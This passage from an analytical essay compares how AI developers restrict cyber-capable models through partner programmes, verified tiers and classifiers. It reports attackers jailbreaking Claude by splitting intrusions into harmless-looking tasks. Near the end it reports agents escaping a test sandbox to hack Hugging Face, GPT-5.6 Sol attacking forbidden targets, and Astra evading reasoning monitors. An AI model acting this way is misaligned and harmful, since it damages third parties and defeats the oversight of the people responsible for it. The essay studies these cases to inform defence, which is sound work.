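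Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), objected to how much depends on "the judgment of a handful of private actors". Three of the eleven launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their clouds. Their inclusion is no sign of favouritism, since they would belong on almost any list of critical software makers, but outsiders cannot check the less obvious choices.

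### The expansion and the six-to-twelve-month forecast

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations and governments rely on. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

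Some members announced that they had joined, and Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to do so. Others stayed anonymous, including a few Indian organisations mentioned in Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but Anthropic justified the expansion mainly on the grounds that little time was left. It expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months of the announcement, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had already begun offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders on 7 May, and a source familiar with the model called it roughly on par with Mythos,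 according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Because OpenAI also restricted its model, defenders kept their head start, but they would lose it if a company released an equally strong model without restrictions.

The forecast is also an argument against keeping the programme small. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even with 200 members, Glasswing reached at most one in a thousand of them directly. The others had to rely on members' patches and on weaker public models.

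### Is the restriction a marketing device?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell can increase demand for it. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to a company that builds a bomb and then offers chosen customers a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. (The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was the credit it gave partners, not a price.) The computer scientist Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* for discounting almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders can verify it.

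Other critics questioned how special the model was. The security firm AISLE found that open-weight models could detect several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could. But AISLE had given its models the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan, quoted by Nolan, replied that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving that it leads to a working exploit. In the clinics' software, AISLE's test would amount to showing a model the function with the missing check and asking what was wrong with it.

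Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims from the first day. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the fix in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March, and saw that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text has not changed since April.

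Better evidence came later. AISI's tests provided some of the outside verification Newport wanted, although nobody was defending the test networks. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source projects, and reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported on 22 May that 90.6% of these flaws were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. The model had therefore overrated a flaw or reported one that wasn't real in more than a third of these cases, but the remaining 1,094 flaws were serious.

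Marcus renewed the charge in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. He mocked the idea that a model too dangerous to release in April had become safe to sell two months later. The timing does look bad for Anthropic. On 2 June it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it said its new guardrails were good enough. Goldman (2026) notes that this came just over a week after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

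The details of what Anthropic released resolve part of the contradiction. In the June announcement, it had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that they would also catch some legitimate security work. The public got the model with most of its dual-use cyber abilities blocked, while Mythos 5, which lacked those blocks, stayed restricted. It remains unclear how Anthropic became confident so quickly.

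OpenAI's behaviour also counts against the idea that the danger was invented. Altman had conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and a few weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. It may have been copying a successful sales technique, but doing so meant turning away customers. Most plausibly, Anthropic faced a real risk and also benefited from the attention. Willison, who was not a trusted partner, reached much the same view on the day of the launch. He granted that such claims build buzz, but still thought that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

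### Where the programme stands now

Glasswing kept admitting members over the summer. Oxide Computer Company (2026), an American server maker, joined on 28 July. In August Anthropic said it was still expanding the programme with the US government, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, this time entirely in credits.

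On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Glasswing members are moving to the top tier, Specialized Access. They keep their existing access on the same terms and do not need new approval for current models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

New applicants for that tier can no longer qualify just by operating critical infrastructure, as they could under Glasswing. They must show that they are authorised to carry out test attacks on such systems, for example power grids or the networks banks use to pay one another, and that the tier below would block their work. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and approves up to 25 users per organisation. It also requires background checks, company-controlled devices, restrictions on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant logins, among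 other controls.

Mythos has become much easier to get. All three tiers include it, and the lowest is open to individual researchers, whom Anthropic usually promises a decision in two days. The original partners had about six months, from April to October, before Anthropic opened direct access to anyone who could pass its checks. In the 2025 theory's terms, Anthropic moved from Deny by Default to Manage Access while its models were getting stronger. Based on capability alone, the limits should have become tighter, but under the theory a developer can loosen them if its safeguards hold back the most dangerous uses. The wider programme therefore depends on those safeguards and on how well Anthropic can tell who is applying.

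## The case for checking who the user is

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes a model's safeguards for people who prove their identity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the code or attack the people who run it.

A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is real and a thief who wants to exploit it can send the same request, word for word. A filter that checks only the text, however accurate, must allow both or refuse both. To tell them apart, the provider needs other information, such as who the user is, how the account has behaved and whose computers the work will affect. OpenAI therefore argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

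OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about who should choose the defenders. A week after the launch of Project Glasswing, the company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria that defenders of any size could meet and that software could increasingly apply. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

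Wider access could help the clinics protect themselves before they install a patch. In a small partner programme, the maintainers get the strong model and the clinics wait for a patch, which leaves the clinic whose technician comes only on Thursdays exposed for three weeks. With wider access, he could use a model on his first visit to search the logs for accounts that had requested one document after another, and to write a rule that blocks such requests until he installs the fix. OpenAI lists detection and temporary blocking among the tasks it wants its models to do. This kind of help also helps with weaknesses that no software maker can patch, such as the remote login at Colonial Pipeline.

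However, an identity check does not prove what someone intends. A thief with a clean record could pass it, though his name would then be attached to his requests. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still stop verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

At first the programme mainly reduced refusals. Individuals could verify their identity to use GPT-5.3-Codex for riskier security work, and research teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with access to more permissive models. OpenAI expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to release cyber-capable models soon, and it wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first.

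In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. This version of GPT-5.4 refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. Most programs and nearly all malware circulate in this machine-readable form. OpenAI first gave access to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI summed up its premise that the capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

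The next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, began in May as a preview that was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. The full version, released on 22 June, was both more permissive and more capable. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Verification now determined both how capable a model a user could get and how often it refused.

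By then OpenAI was using the name Daybreak for its wider security work, and in August it introduced the two current tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red is for advanced vulnerability research, building exploits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

Users who pass the checks still need a way to pay for the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This is 100 times the $10 million in credits OpenAI committed in February, and it goes to defenders that a programme for the largest software makers would mostly miss.

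### What an applicant must show and accept

Suppose the researcher applies for Blue as an individual. She needs a paid ChatGPT plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret nobody can copy. A passkey on her phone or in a password manager does not count. She can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.

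The hardware key prevents a thief from taking over the researcher's verified status by tricking her into typing her password into a fake login page. From June, OpenAI required Advanced Account Security for individuals who used its most permissive models. In August, it announced that every individual member would need a hardware key, and it gave existing members until 1 October to comply. If the researcher loses all her keys and recovery codes, OpenAI's support staff cannot let her back in, which is harsh but also prevents a thief from persuading them to hand over her account.

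OpenAI also requires her to make legal attestations, monitors her activity and restricts her to approved uses. She may test only systems that she owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Organisations go through a separate process, and in May OpenAI let them attest that their own login systems resist phishing.

These requirements are fairly objective, since an applicant can read them and see whether she meets them, but the decision is harder to examine. If OpenAI rejects her, its support staff can neither overrule the decision nor explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret may stop thieves from learning how to pass them, but it also leaves an honest applicant unable to correct a mistake. In at least one case, OpenAI removed some individual members from Blue by mistake, because of a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again without guaranteeing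 approval.

### Why Blue changes so little and retraining changes so much

In August, OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as those to bypass a login, gain higher privileges on a machine or combine several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
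| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Two safeguards can block a request to GPT-5.6 Sol. One is a set of classifiers that run alongside the model, which OpenAI can switch off for a particular account. The other is the model's own tendency to refuse, which is trained into its weights. Blue removes only the classifiers, so the completion rate cannot rise above the share of requests that Sol itself would answer, which was 2.0% in this test. If the test had 200 requests, Sol's two results would differ by a single answer.

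OpenAI had to retrain the model to lower the inner barrier. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, training it to refuse less and to do better at specialised work such as finding zero-days. Less refusal probably explains most of the jump, because Sol already had the skill. On ExploitBench, a hard test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit.

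Sol's success on ExploitBench also shows that its refusals depend heavily on the request and the setting. For its own test, OpenAI chose requests from the most sensitive kinds of work, so the 2.0% figure is a poor guide to how Blue performs on code review or malware analysis. The researcher may well get her proof through Blue, since in May GPT-5.5 wrote an exploit for a verified user who wanted to test a fix. A professional whom companies ask to break into their systems would need Red. Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

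In one request that OpenAI published with the results, the user asks for a complete tool that gets past a Mac's protection for stored secrets and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. The user doesn't say whose Mac it is, so either a tester with permission or a thief could have written the request. A model that completes 95% of such requests does very little to separate the two, so OpenAI has to do that through its checks on members and its monitoring.

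### GPT-6 Cyber and its first users

On 5 November OpenAI introduced a stronger model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI trained it to find flaws, prove that attackers could use them, and avoid anything its users have placed off limits. It is a specialised version of GPT-6 Astra and, like Astra, is rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

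OpenAI's researchers tried it on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same harness. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, and the exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. The model also found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. (June's ExploitGym scores are not comparable, because OpenAI rebuilt its version of the test over the summer.)

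At launch, only a small group of approved Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, through the API and Codex. OpenAI said it would extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's support guide from November still lists a separate approval step for GPT-6 Cyber, whereas every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

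This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said in April. A company that meets the published requirements for Red may still have to wait while OpenAI gives its best cyber model to customers it has selected. For those weeks, OpenAI was running something close to a partner programme. The delay is understandable for a model rated Critical, but it suggests that objective criteria play a smaller part in deciding who gets access as models become more dangerous.

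### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has moved the other way, from selected partners towards verified applicants. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives much the same reasoning as OpenAI does. Because cyber skills are dual use, Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, and vetted professionals can apply to have fewer requests blocked. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for using Claude without its filters.

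| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals; Astra with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations, according to OpenAI's August announcement | Exploit building, red teaming | GPT-5.6-Cyber and Astra with fewer refusals; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
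| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Security monitoring, malware analysis, incident response | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming | The same, with fewer blocks |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations authorised to test critical infrastructure | Test attacks on such systems | The same, with the fewest blocks |

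The companies divide the work between tiers in similar ways, but OpenAI gives higher tiers different models, while Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and changes how much its classifiers block. The researcher could therefore use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, through the lowest tier, though with more blocks than a professional red team would face. As a Blue member at OpenAI, she would get fewer refusals only on models weaker than Astra. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and in November it widened an early test.

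Anthropic's approach works only if the company can adjust much of its blocking from outside the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic can change what a customer gets without training another version. OpenAI's August test shows that this method has a limit, because looser classifiers would barely help if Mythos had strong refusals of its own.

Anthropic also asks for more security in return for fewer blocks. Members of Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). An API key works like a password for programs, so anyone who copies one can use the account. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the 30-day retention rule also covers members' Mythos traffic, but eligible members who already had zero data retention can keep it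 for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's new monitoring system is ready.

Mythos 5.2 also costs less, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Shao notes that Google now runs a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### The dispute over Daybreak members' data

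Members of these programmes let the provider monitor their work. In late October, members of Daybreak Blue learned by email that from 29 November OpenAI would also use sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", even if they had turned off the setting that shares conversations for training. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, explains that Advanced Account Security turns this setting off automatically. OpenAI required members to use that security feature, so the requirement had also kept their work out of training.

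Security researchers publicly objected to letting OpenAI train on their sessions, which can contain details of unfixed flaws, often from clients who have demanded secrecy. If the researcher had found the missing check while working for the clinics' software company, she could not have agreed to the training without breaking her promise of secrecy, even if no future model ever reproduced the flaw. Others feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with their businesses, according to Johnson.

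OpenAI soon sent a second email promising personal-account users a way to keep their Daybreak sessions out of training. Matin, now a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson on the day of the GPT-6 Cyber launch that members could continue to opt out. He said the notice had been about safety, because Daybreak involves riskier activity than ordinary use and OpenAI wanted to be clear that it could use the data to prevent abuse. He said OpenAI did not intend to train on defenders' work.

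That is narrower than the first email, which gave safeguards as only one example of how OpenAI would improve its models. If the opt-out works as promised, the clarification removes the most serious objection, but OpenAI may still use sessions that a safety review has flagged. Members also have to find and turn on the new control, as Cornelißen points out, when previously they had to do nothing.

The plan never applied to business and enterprise accounts, only to personal ones. People with personal accounts include the independent researchers OpenAI had promised to treat as equals when it argued for open criteria.

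## The case for blocking automated attacks, whoever asks

A thief who passes an identity check, or steals a verified user's account, can use everything the model does for verified users. Some people would therefore limit what the model does instead of who uses it. They would let it explain how a kind of attack works and help a programmer fix the flaw it exploits, but not let it break into a network by itself for anyone. They argue that a thief can reach far more victims with a model that carries out attacks than with one that only gives advice. They also point out that a model can do damage even when its user is honest.

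### Degrees of automation

The thief who wants the clinics' medical records could hand over a little of the work or nearly all of it.

| Degree of automation | What the model does | What the thief still does | What limits the number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a technique | Describes how attacks of this kind work | Everything else, including adapting the attack to each clinic | His skill and time |
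| Doing one step | Writes an exploit, say, or sorts stolen files | Connects the steps and recovers when one fails | His time and some skill |
| Running a whole intrusion | Goes from first contact to stolen records | Picks the clinic and approves important decisions | The time he needs to supervise |
| Running many at once | Does the same at hundreds of clinics in parallel | Supplies the list and the goal | The price of computing, and the chance that somebody notices |

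A single step of an attack can take a lot of work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known vulnerability in the core of Windows. But for each victim, an attacker with that exploit still has to get it onto the victim's machine, find the valuable data and try something else when the attack fails. A model that runs whole intrusions takes over most of that work.

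### Why skilled labour matters

A shortage of skilled attackers has protected most organisations for more than a decade, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The attackers who stole data from the credit agency Equifax worked on it for months. People with such skills concentrated on a few valuable targets, because a small clinic, for example, was rarely worth a week of their time. Everybody else faced crude automated attacks that used known flaws.

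Some invented figures show how a model changes this. Suppose an expert charges the thief $1,000 per attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success yields records worth $3,000. The thief would pay $10,000 for every $3,000 he earned, so he would leave the clinics alone. If a model run costs $20 and succeeds as often, he would pay $200 for the same $3,000. Attacking all 300 clinics would cost $6,000 and bring in about $90,000. He would still profit if only one run in a hundred succeeded.

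The model therefore doesn't need expert hacking skills. It can also read what it finds inside each network and tailor the extortion to the victim, which used to take too much labour to be worthwhile against small targets.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that real attackers want stealth and reliability, and may avoid a tool that fails unpredictably. They answer that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, but spread because they were cheap. This answer is convincing for clinics without security staff, but less so for a bank, whose security team might notice the first ten failures and block the eleventh attempt.

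Anthropic's records of banned accounts give some support to the distinction between advice and action. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

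Anthropic designed the score, and part of it measures how much the model contributed to the harm, so people who delegate more tend to score higher regardless of the damage they do. Better detection may also explain some of the rise. The weak relationship between users' technical skill and the rest of their score is more interesting. The one account holder who scored 100 used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. That attacker stood out for building a harness that let Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another.

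### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

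The operators misled Claude about who they were. Their harness split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of the model. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take.

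Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of its requests. At peak, it carried out several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on the task. Even an operator who needed ten minutes for every hour of Claude's work could supervise six intrusions at once.

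Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Somebody had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted the account and its importance. The Stack, a technology publication, collected complaints that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints. Without them, other companies could not search their own systems for the intruders or check the story. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

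Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes three academics. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them.

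This disagreement is partly about whether to count commands or decisions. Claude ran nearly all the commands, while people made most of the important decisions. The labour argument depends mainly on the commands, since typing and waiting used to take up most of an intruder's time. But this group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it still got into only a few of its 30 targets. The campaign is evidence that a skilled team can do more with fewer people, but it provides little evidence about what a novice could do.

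### Automated attacks in 2026

Newer cases involve smaller groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic included technical traces for several of them, and it noted that Microsoft had independently described part of one campaign in July.

That campaign belonged to a Russian-speaking espionage group with more than 20 targets, mostly connected with Ukraine and European governments. Attackers normally have to spend time changing their malware once defenders learn to recognise it. This group had AI agents watch for such detections and rebuild the malware until security products no longer recognised it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

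A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. It set up workflows in which agents searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, even while the group's members were away. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Criminals were even faster. Anthropic linked several groups of them to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one theft, they took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, they started with one stolen token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

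A lone French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the whole month-long campaign on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Checking the keys' owners would have found only honest customers, but a limit on the model's actions would have applied to anyone using the keys, including the activist.

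People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that they often oversaw the attacks rather than carrying them out themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the attacks as cheaper, not new. That fits the labour argument, which implies more attacks rather than cleverer ones. Several of the attackers were skilled, though, and one member of the Chinese-speaking group had interned at a security company. Anthropic also picked the most notable cases it knew of, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

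All the cyberattacks in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none that used Fable or Mythos. The blocks on Fable may partly explain this, but the public could use the model for less than three months of the period.

### How Fable 5 blocks attacks on a public channel

Fable 5 is the clearest attempt to apply this idea to a model that anyone can use. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic runs classifiers alongside it to detect both attempts to exploit vulnerabilities and "agentic hacking", meaning the other steps of an intrusion, such as scouting a network and moving through it. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice.

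If the researcher and the thief both ask Fable to exploit the clinics' missing check, both should get Opus instead. The researcher cannot lift the block on Fable by proving who she is, so she would have to apply for Mythos.

The classifiers block even the writing of a single exploit, not just whole intrusions. Spies showed in 2025 that a harness can feed a model an attack in small pieces, so a classifier that allowed every separate step would probably allow the whole attack. The drawback is that Fable also refuses small requests from researchers in order to stop thieves from getting help with much larger ones.

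In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. However, the testers did not try to evade the classifiers, and they had Fable block requests outright instead of passing them to Opus. Passing requests to Opus matters because the attackers in the September report accomplished a good deal with Opus models. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but attackers blocked from using Fable, the strongest model, can still get some help.

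Anthropic also looks for misuse after Fable has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These assessments come too late to stop the answer, but since June they have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

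At launch, the blocks affected fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average. That figure includes blocks on biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It is also a poor measure of how often security workers were blocked, since most people never ask Fable about hacking. If one session in 50 involved security work and Fable blocked all of them, those blocks would affect only 2% of all sessions.

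Anthropic had promised to make its cautious classifiers more precise. After US export controls took the model offline in June, the company added another classifier (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). In September, it said some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

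Fable 5.2 reduced the interruptions again, blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If both cybersecurity reductions applied to someone who was blocked ten times a week in the summer, that person would now be blocked less than twice a week.

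Fable still blocks work such as penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as they were in 5.1, which would mean the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests. It still uses Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity, although it now uses the newer Opus 5 for biology. Blocked users therefore fall further behind everyone else as Fable improves.

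### When the model exceeds its instructions

Suppose the researcher has passed every identity check and tells a coding agent to prove the flaw on her test copy. The agent gets stuck, finds a password for a real clinic's server among her files and continues on that server. Nobody wanted to commit a crime, so no check on users could have prevented this. OpenAI treats this as a separate risk from misuse and requires safeguards against both for models like Astra.

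OpenAI had a similar incident in the summer of 2026 while testing its models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. Johnson describes this as one of a series of unauthorised hacks involving OpenAI's 5.6 models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

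Here the user was the developer itself. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in. That supports limiting a model's actions whoever is using it. But a company that wants to know how well a model can hack has to let it try, so somebody will always be running the model with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, some of which may be impossible, and planted tempting targets in the security systems around the simulated test environment. A model could keep working on its assigned exploit or cheat by attacking those systems. OpenAI set the cyber safeguards to observe without blocking. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks.

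In a second test, the model was doing office work when an automatic reviewer rejected one of its commands. The model could stop, look for a safer way, try a similar command or get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

These are good results for Astra, but a clean record cannot rule out rare failures. If a model makes no forbidden attempts in 100 tests, its true rate on similar tasks could still plausibly be as high as 3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a larger simulation, covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received flags for serious misaligned behaviour, but about half as many as Sol.

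The same overview reports that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still matter because OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning.

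OpenAI also reported that in internal tests, GPT-6 Cyber kept to the limits of a task better than earlier models did. It had trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Eric Wallace, a researcher at the company, told reporters that customers feared a similar accident while testing their own networks. The training should help prevent one, but it also makes a good score on similar tests less informative, because the model has been trained for them. A customer's network will contain ways to exceed a task's limits that nobody thought to simulate.

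### Confining attack agents to test ranges

Zhuo and colleagues propose to keep offensive agents, meaning models set up to carry out attacks, inside closed test ranges. The ranges would faithfully copy real systems but have no route to the public internet. The agents would have only the tools they needed, and a tamper-evident log would record everything they did. Developers would test each version and use its score to decide where it may run.

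In the clinics' case, the agent would attack a copy of the service that sends out test results and find the missing check. Its records would yield a suggested patch and a test to catch the flaw if it returned. Developers would also use such records to train separate agents that only detect attacks, find their causes and repair the damage. They could release these defensive agents widely while keeping the attacking agent in the range.

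The proposal dates from February 2026, and the later Hugging Face incident showed how much it depends on reliable isolation. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to stay in an isolated environment. A purpose-built range might be more secure, but it would have to contain models whose main skill is getting past defenses.

Copies also leave out local weaknesses. The remote login that let intruders into Colonial Pipeline would not appear in a range unless someone knew to copy it. It may also be hard to train an agent to repair a flaw without it learning how to exploit the flaw. An agent that understands a missing check well enough to fix it could explain the attack to a thief in one sentence. Separating repair from exploitation would work better for flaws that take a lot of extra skill to exploit.

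### Defenders need automation too

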